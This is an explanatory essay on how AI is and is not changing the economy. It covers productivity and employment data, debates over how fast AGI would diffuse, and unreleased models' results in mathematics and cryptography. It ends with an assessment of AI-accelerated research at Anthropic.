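Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new AI tools, so the gains did not come only from hiring better people. But the extra sales may be due as much to demand for Claude as to its help with selling.

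Anthropic has plenty of AI, technical staff and enthusiasm, but it also found a new bottleneck in human attention. Even non-technical staff would need half of the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees now build tools to monitor the agents.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms for two regional branches of the Federal Reserve. These executives also thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured figures showed. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* found that about 95% of the sentences on AI and productivity in companies' earnings calls with investors were about gains still to come.

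### Spending on AI and benefiting from it

The clearest effect of AI on the economy so far is the money companies spend to build it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined cash flow from operations.

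Yet Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. When a company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract the same amount for imports, so GDP doesn't change.

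The stock market boom that came with the buildout made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, and the gain is about 0.6% when that extra spending is included. Furman stresses that this estimate comes from only one model, the Federal Reserve's main public model of the economy.

Neither estimate measures how useful AI is. Furman deliberately left out productivity gains, so the 0.3% would be the same if nobody had used the new data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, also finds that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs enough to add to inflation.

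Economists look for a benefit from AI in productivity. Output per hour is the simplest measure, but it also rises when workers get more equipment or firms run their existing staff and machines harder. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a total factor productivity series that removes these effects and those of changes in workers' skills and experience. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares three periods.

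| Average growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adjusted total factor productivity | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point, but the adjusted series accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase. Most of the rest comes from more equipment per worker and from firms using what they already had more intensively. In the year to early 2026, as AI use was spreading, the adjusted series grew by only 0.07%, according to the St. Louis Fed. Single-year figures are unreliable, though, and statisticians often revise them.

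### The case that gains are already visible

In March, the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he now sees signs of AI in the national productivity figures, having changed his mind after a large upward revision. Chad Syverson's comparison of industries for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) gives this view some support. Contributions to productivity growth tended to pick up more in industries that had adopted more AI, but the pattern was weak enough to be due to chance. It became much stronger without retail, where productivity surged despite little use of AI, though Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky.

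Li made a similar comparison with different years and was less encouraged. Professional services' contribution had risen more than any other industry's. Information, finance and education also use a lot of AI, but their contributions had not grown faster than before.

Some evidence from individual firms is stronger. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) summarises a working paper by Tania Babina and colleagues covering 2018 to 2024, which found that productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at firms that increased their investment in AI. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the finding is largely about older kinds of AI, such as systems that forecast demand. Well-run firms may also be more likely both to invest in AI and to grow.

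The main problem for the optimists is that output per hour began to grow faster around mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. Syverson mentions the wave of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic as another likely cause. AI could have taken over as a cause since then, and he thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the speedup lasts.

Economists in the 1990s also could not tell that they were in a productivity boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of fast growth. At the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on the adjusted series. Using only data up to 1997, the model's result was also inconclusive, although the 1990s boom was already under way.

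### What GDP misses

Suppose a family used to pay a translator $50 for an official letter and now gets it from a free chatbot. The family has the same letter and $50 more, but GDP is $50 lower until they spend the money on something else. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so much of what they gain never appears in GDP.

AI revenue grows far more slowly than the amount of AI produced, because the price of a given ability falls almost as fast as the quantity rises. Conversable Economist describes a study by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who estimate that about $250 billion a year is spent on computing power for AI. American AI computing capacity more than triples each year, and the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls by about two thirds each year. Together these would multiply the amount of AI by at least nine each year, and Korinek and McKelvey's own estimate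 is more than twenty.

AI does not necessarily become twenty times as valuable each year. A user whose emails were already good enough gains little from a model that writes them at a tenth of the cost. National accounts also leave out much of the staff time that firms spend reorganising, so measured productivity is too low in the early years of the J-curve.

OpenAI's revenue is a rough measure of how much users value AI, because people rarely keep paying for something useless. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The $70 billion figure that circulated in September counted sales through partners in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20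 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

Fifty billion dollars is about 0.15% of American GDP, and OpenAI sells worldwide. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Revenue therefore covered less than half of OpenAI's costs, which included developing future models.

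Revenue understates the benefit to people who use ChatGPT for free or would pay more for it, and overstates the benefit to a company that can't explain its $10 million bill. Two months of flat revenue are also weak evidence about demand for AI in general, since some customers may have moved to Gemini or Claude.

### Jobs

In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% saw no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But firms may not notice, or may not want to say, that they would have hired more people without AI.

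Most evidence of an effect concerns hiring, especially of young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A slowdown that affected all jobs equally could not have caused this gap, but a shock that mainly hit exposed jobs could have. Technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

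The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US put the number higher, at 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off.

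The report is right to present AI only as a possible cause. The decline began in April 2023, but that September only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. AI can hardly have caused the early part of the decline by doing the work, although some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected it to. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing at their old pace.

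Findings from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no clear fall in total employment. This would be consistent with firms slowly replacing fewer of the people who left, though the timing raises the same doubt as in the United States. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had greatly reduced hiring. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

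Interviews can identify causes better than statistics, because managers know why they left a post empty. The people Anthropic interviewed described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic's own hiring has shifted away from junior technical posts, and its managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. This fits the American and French figures for young workers. But both accounts come from companies that use AI far more than most, so they can't show how much of a national decline AI explains.

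### Weak models, slow uptake or late statistics?

Measurement problems probably hide some of AI's benefit, but they can't hide a transformation. Nine in ten executives said that AI had changed neither productivity nor employment at their own firms, and errors in GDP don't affect those answers. Statisticians also couldn't easily miss a surge in the number of houses built or patients treated.

Slow and shallow uptake fits more of the evidence. A year ago, only about one worker in eight used generative AI every day. Few organisations have changed how they work, and existing customers keep finding more uses for it. The gains at Anthropic also suggest that current models can do a lot for a firm that reorganises around them.

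Weak models are harder to rule out as an explanation, because people use a tool less when they have to check everything it does. Li's comparison gives some reason to doubt that slow uptake is the only problem. If it were, finance and information, which adopted AI early, should by now be contributing more to productivity growth than they used to. But even in those industries most use may still be shallow, and most of the evidence on results describes models that were out of date by the autumn of 2026. If firms in finance and information come to use much better models all day and productivity growth still doesn't rise, slow uptake will no longer explain it.

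## Would a true AGI overcome the obstacles to its own use?

Most firms that use AI today still need someone to decide what it should do, connect it to the right files and check the results. Some people expect an AGI to do most of this for itself. If they are right, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how firms would adopt AGI, because electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them.

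### A worker instead of a tool

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to how economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital. Machines count as capital, which does nothing until a person finds a use for it. Byrnes defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and operating unfamiliar robots after a little practice. Such a machine would find its own work, as people do.

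*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Byrnes asking people who expect AI to spread slowly how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. A country doesn't need decades to reorganise itself before a newly arrived engineer can work there, and Byrnes thinks an AGI could do whatever the engineer does to fit in.

In another essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes compares this with two milder views. Many economists assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new use, such as industrial design. Many AI researchers reply that other AIs will do the adapting. Byrnes thinks AGI won't need adapting, just as nobody had to breed a new kind of human before people could become industrial designers.

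He is describing an AI that can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Today's models can't do this. He expects that language models never will, but that a different kind of AI will, probably in 5 to 25 years. The slow uptake of chatbots is therefore not evidence against his view.

The immigrant analogy works better for getting a job than for changing an economy. Someone who has run a trading desk abroad may find a similar post within weeks, but very few immigrants have such a record. Most start lower down and get more responsibility as they prove themselves. Doctors and lawyers often have to requalify first. An AGI would also start without a record, though it could build one faster. A thousand copies working for one month would give employers more than 80 years of work to examine. That would reveal common mistakes, but not whether a bridge the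 AGI designed will still be safe in 20 years.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some researchers expect advanced AI systems to act as "drop-in remote workers". Patel thinks such a worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up what the firm's other AIs had already learned. Hiring people is also risky, because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones. If one hire in four turns out badly, a firm that takes on 20 people should expect about five bad hires. A firm that tests one AI thoroughly can run 20 copies of it, although any fault the test missed will be in all 20.

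Yet firms hire people all the time. Patel concludes that if models were as capable as people, firms would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on them. He therefore calls slow diffusion an excuse, or "cope".

This is a good argument that today's models are not AGI, but it doesn't show that diffusion is unimportant. If AI companies never released another model, use would almost certainly keep growing for years as firms found more for the existing models to do, and all of that growth would be diffusion. The Carnegie Endowment lists both unreliable models and friction inside organisations as reasons adoption could be slow, and a single firm can easily have both problems.

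### Amodei's two exponentials

Amodei took a position between the two in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that models' capabilities are growing on a fast exponential, and that their spread through the economy is also exponential but lags behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can set it up very easily, yet small start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The food company's lawyers have to approve the contract, and its security and compliance staff have to approve the tool. Its leaders have to decide that the tool is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. An old program that checks code before release may also need rewriting,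 which Claude can do, but only after somebody tells it to.

Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence that the second exponential is fast. Revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. At least the last figure is annualised, meaning it scales up recent sales to a full year. Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

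Anthropic's revenue growth sped up at first. Its stock market filing implies revenue of about $16.8 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $67 billion. That is about seven times the rate at the start of the year, and more than what tenfold yearly growth would have produced by then. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose by 45%, a pace that would increase it only 4.4-fold in a year. Amodei had said that even his "country of geniuses" would not be an infinitely compelling product, and that its sales might grow three- to tenfold a year.

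It is impossible to tell from revenue alone how much of this growth is diffusion, because the models were improving at the same time. A firm that spends ten times as much may have found new uses for AI, or may finally have a model that works. Much of the growth also comes from programming, which Patel considers a special case. A model can read a company's existing code and learn much of what a new programmer would take months to learn. Few other jobs have such a complete written record, so AI may spread through them more slowly.

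Amodei's spending plans show how unsure he is about the second exponential. He had a hunch that the geniuses would arrive within one or two years, and thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that, or conceivably five. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead. If it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and took in only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore ordered less than it would have if Amodei had expected the revenue to follow immediately.

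### What a 20-year delay would do

Cunningham asks what would happen if AGI arrived and the economy took decades to adjust. In his draft, he assumes that potential output, what the economy could produce if everyone made full use of AGI, doubles every year. Actual output closes part of the gap each year, at a pace that would leave half of it after 20 years if potential output stopped growing. Cunningham considers this pace a very conservative reading of research on how technologies spread.

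With a half-life of 20 years, about 3.4% of the gap closes each year (1 − 0.5^(1/20)). Suppose potential and actual output both start at 1. After a year, potential output is 2, so the gap is 1 and actual output rises by 0.034. A year later, potential output is 4, the gap is almost 3 and actual output rises by 0.10.

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth in actual output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
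| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.87 | 36% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.89 | 55% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 68 | 98% |

After five years the economy is almost three times its original size. With a 20-year half-life, it eventually doubles every year and stays about four years behind its potential. The first year would look like an ordinary good year, so normal GDP figures soon after AGI arrived would not show that AGI had failed to change the economy.

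The result depends on two assumptions, and the first is that potential output doubles. Cunningham starts with 100 million AGIs, roughly the number of high-end AI chips likely to exist in 2030, and doubles their number every year. Nobody knows how many chips an AGI would need. If each needed ten chips instead of one, the AI workforce would reach any given size 3.3 years later. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming chip would be enough.

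Doubling the number of workers also doesn't double output if they share the same machines. In the standard formula that Cunningham uses, labour earns two thirds of income, so doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59%. (The draft gives a third, which seems to be a slip.) He expects the stock of machines to catch up "pretty soon". If the economy invests 20% of its output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, potential output after five years is about 13 times its starting level instead of 32 times. Physical work would also need robots, which manufacturers could at first build only in small numbers. But AGIs working as researchers might speed up technical progress enough to make up the difference.

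The second assumption, that the economy closes a fixed share of the gap, matters even more because it means the economy changes faster the further it falls behind. Actual output grows by 3% of the starting economy in the first year and by 34 times the starting economy in the tenth. There is some reason to expect a speedup, since a larger gap means a larger reward for closing it. But a larger reward doesn't make concrete set faster, and it may not make a parliament pass laws faster.

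This table compares four cases.

| Potential output | Actual output | Size after 5 years | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Closes 3.4% of the gap a year | 2.9 times | 68 times |
| Labour doubles every year and machines catch up gradually | Closes 3.4% of the gap a year | 1.8 times | 21 times |
| Grows by 30% a year | Closes 3.4% of the gap a year | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
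| Doubles every year | Grows by 10% a year, whatever the gap | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

Growth of 10% a year is roughly what China managed in its best decades, and it would be extraordinary in a rich country. But after ten years the economy would be less than a twentieth of the size it reaches in Cunningham's version, which assumes the same AI. The dispute is therefore largely about whether anything could hold an economy to a fixed pace when there is so much to gain from going faster.

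### Permission, liability and refusal

Narayanan and Kapoor think that laws and institutions could hold back even a true AGI. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that this is how it should be. Individuals learn new tools slowly but fairly predictably, whereas nobody can say how long reforming an institution will take. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

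Cunningham argues that regulation would have to hold output much further below its potential than it does now, so the rewards for getting around the rules, or for breaking away from the country that imposed them, would become enormous. This is plausible for a factory, which can move abroad, but less so for air traffic control, where a single authority runs the system and nobody can set up a rival. In air traffic control, a large potential gain has not been enough to overcome the obstacles.

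Liability could slow the adoption of AGI even where no rule forbids its use. A surgeon who makes a serious mistake can lose the right to practise, and the patient can sue. An AGI has no licence or savings to lose, so its owner or the hospital would have to accept the risk. Insurers could soon learn how often it made common mistakes, but they would have little evidence for estimating the risk of rare disasters.

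Employers may also hesitate to replace their staff. A column in the Oman Observer lists contracts, union rules, morale and politics as reasons a company might delay, and predicts that many companies will hire fewer people instead. That would be slow, since a firm that lost a tenth of its staff each year and replaced none would take between six and seven years to halve its workforce.

Customers might prefer people to machines. Cunningham accepts that many would pay extra for a human teacher or therapist even if they couldn't tell the difference, but he points out that this would not stop the output of everything else from doubling. He also notes that for 200 years people have mostly moved the other way, for example from local musicians to recordings. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) supports the point about output with a model of an economy with AGI. In the model, people may keep some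 work, but only work that growth doesn't depend on, and the economy then grows as fast as its computing power. A law requiring human workers would have a larger effect than a preference, because it would also bind customers who were happy to use a machine.

Narayanan also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a 2026 conference talk published in AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) look at programming in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* because AI has advanced furthest there. Programming is a good test because programmers need no licence.

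Amodei agrees that a model can write 90% of a company's code without replacing 90% of its programmers. It might next write all the code, and later do every task programmers do today, while the programmers move on to managing it. But he expects demand for programmers to fall by 90% eventually. Programmers' continued employment is weak evidence about AGI in Byrnes's sense, because today's models still can't run a software company by themselves.

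### Firms that need no persuading

Most of these obstacles arise because an AI company has to sell to organisations that are slow to change. An AGI that could run a business could compete with those organisations instead. Its spread would then depend on how quickly customers switched to it rather than how quickly the organisations learned to use it.

Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a job and spends $70 of that on staff and $25 on other costs. An AI-run rival with the same other costs spends $7 on computing instead of $70 on staff, so it could charge $50 and make a profit of $18. If a fifth of the agency's clients look for a new supplier each year and all of them choose the rival, the agency will lose about half of its business in three years, whether or not its managers ever approved the use of AI.

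AI-run firms would work best where customers can judge the result and anyone may enter the market, as in software, advertising and design. An AI-run hospital would still need a licence, and an AI-run airline would have to use the same air traffic control as other airlines. Someone would also have to own the firm and answer for it in court.

Competition could also provoke resistance. Firms that had lost half their business in three years would have good reason to ask for legal protection, as would their employees. The rewards for getting around the rules would grow with the gap, as Cunningham says, but so would the number of people who wanted stricter rules. The result could vary widely between countries, and a country that protected its translators would soon face cheaper competition from one that didn't.

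### What forecasters expect

Economists who have considered something close to AGI expect surprisingly little from it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Cunningham cites, ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists. On average, they gave a 14% chance to its "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI performs as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

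When they assumed this happened, their median forecast for GDP growth was 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. The American economy would then be about 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%. They expected a much bigger change in work, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62.6% to 55% by 2050 and AI causing about half of that fall.

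Some of the economists mentioned past delays between the spread of a technology and its effect on productivity. Others mentioned the time it takes to build power stations and data centres, an ageing population, wars, or the fact that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Construction times are a strong reason to expect a slow start, but they don't explain slow growth in 2050, after 20 years of building. The lack of a precedent is not very persuasive, because no economy has ever had robots like these.

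Cunningham also reports the defence that AGI could either raise GDP or wreck it, and that the middle estimate averages the two. He replies that the forecasts should then have a much wider range, with lower figures at the bottom. But the economists' pessimistic forecasts were generally higher in the rapid scenario than in their ordinary forecast. His objection seems fair. The economists may have good reasons to expect an economy with such machines to grow at 3.5%, but fear of a catastrophe doesn't seem to be the main one.

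AI researchers have also predicted a very long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey with a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, because the estimate for full automation was 2164 in the previous survey, and framing a question differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

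At the other extreme, some researchers expect explosive growth. Cunningham lists work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among the main arguments for it. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the growth would come from machines building more machines. In a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, Matt Clancy objected that firms would automate tasks slowly, experiments would take time and regulation would get in the way. Slow automation is a reason to expect AGI later, but experiments and regulation could hold back even an existing AGI.

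People can expect explosive growth without expecting it soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on November 27, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up AI research, and much less about how fast a fully capable AI would spread.

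Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but still thinks missing abilities limit what AI can do at work. He writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A human editor spends months learning what Patel and his audience like. In February, Amodei guessed that in one to three years AI would match an editor with six months' experience.

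Video editing would be a good test of Patel's view of diffusion. The work is digital, it needs no licence, and a podcaster can change editors without anyone's approval. If AI becomes as good as an experienced editor and people still do most of the editing five years later, something other than a lack of ability will be slowing its adoption.

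## Can a model change the world before it is released?

A model can have some effects before it is widely used. A proof is just as valid if nobody outside the company ever uses the model that found it. A company can also use a model for its own research months before customers see it, and a model can do damage when only a few people have access to it. Other uses depend on customers, as with an AI video editor that is useless until somebody sends it footage. If the effects that don't require wide use are large enough, AI could change the world without first becoming widespread, whereas electricity had to spread first.

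### Proofs from unreleased models

Some of this autumn's mathematical results came from models that only their makers could use. In papers dated December 4, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. As GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

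In October, without human input, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The algorithm, which Anthropic described in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with problem size. OpenAI released its own refutation that month. Many arguments that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis, and they immediately lost that support. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

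Checking can be just as fast. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

Understanding a proof takes longer. Reading Alpöge's proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. A 76,000-line version that appeared five days later would take 21 hours at the same pace. Mathematicians still have to work out what the proof teaches them about other problems, so even pure mathematics has a small diffusion stage.

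The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel (2026) quotes this objection in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and partly accepts it, because he thinks AI has been best at things like finding counterexamples. But in djbinder's count on LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counterexamples to the 300 most-discussed problems made up a smaller share of AI's results (a fifth) than of people's results over the past decade (a quarter). This does not weaken Ord's main point, since people had posed all of these problems.

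### Two discoveries about encryption

Results in cryptography can affect people who have no interest in mathematics. Two separate discoveries became public within a week and are easy to confuse.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's work on lattice cryptography. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

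As a rough illustration, suppose a problem of size *n* used to take 2ⁿ steps and now takes n^(log₂ n). At n = 1,024, the number of steps falls from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. That is a huge improvement, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still far too many to carry out. The attack would also need a much better quantum computer than anyone has.

Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to a group of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US cryptographic standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The cryptographers expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, though they lowered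 its long-term confidence in lattices of this type.

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to the new standards, and to find and remove several older methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies.

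The agencies did not name a broken method. Working from their guidance that day, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). He considered the lattice result completely theoretical. He even found it mildly reassuring, because it seemed to be the best attack the AI companies had found on the new standards.

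People reacted before they knew what the problem was. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the guidance on the same day. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a confidential briefing, telling people to assume that the warning covered anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common encryption method. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, hit a two-year low as the news spread, according to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), though other things may have contributed.

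On December 3, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said it had assessed Anthropic's published research and remained confident in its new standards. It urged organisations to adopt them much faster, starting with their most critical systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details in a joint statement on December 5, disclosing that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in existing cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new standards. They lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before any AI found them.

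This changed what governments did without anyone outside the two companies needing access to the models. However, governments may not have acted on the discovery itself within days. The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months", reported them promptly and then discussed with the government what to disclose. They are keeping the exact dates secret, so only the public reaction clearly took less than a week.

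Soghoian reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the NSA has halted the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. He thinks stopping the research is unwise and won't work. The companies likewise argue that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They have an interest in continuing, but their argument is plausible because two of them found weaknesses independently.

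### Replacing encryption takes years

A warning can reach every bank in an afternoon, but each bank then has to find every program, cash machine and card reader that uses the old encryption. Only the manufacturers can update some of these, and others may need new hardware. Both ends of a connection also have to support the same encryption method, so one slow supplier can delay its customers.

An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to new cryptography. Their most important systems have to switch by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for digital signatures. The NSA now wants faster progress, but agencies still have to replace equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due sooner. They are young companies with plenty of engineers, and they know what the weakness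 is. An old hospital group will probably need much longer.

Delaying the switch to new encryption also does harm that switching later can't undo, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they know how. Suppose a hospital sends records that should stay private for ten years. It replaces its encryption in year 4, and attackers learn to break the old kind in year 8. Records sent in year 3 should stay private until year 13, but anyone who copied them can read them five years early.

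People therefore respond quickly to information about a weakness when they only have to change a decision, such as which method to use in a new product, but slowly when thousands of organisations have to rebuild something.

### Anthropic's models and the next models

Most obstacles to adoption are much smaller when a company uses its own model. Anthropic doesn't have to sell Claude to itself, and its staff are unusually good at working with AI. If its models speed up its research, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept might prove them wrong.

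The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

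The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. That may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

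METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI's help, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR took no payment and could disclose that the redactions existed, so its conclusion still deserves some trust.

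An economist who watched only the products on sale would notice the speedup in AI progress late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models could be read as one sudden jump followed by the usual pace. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI-driven progress at about twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it based this on expectations for future models rather than on observations.

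#### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Suppose each source used to provide half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If better methods used to provide two thirds of the progress, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.

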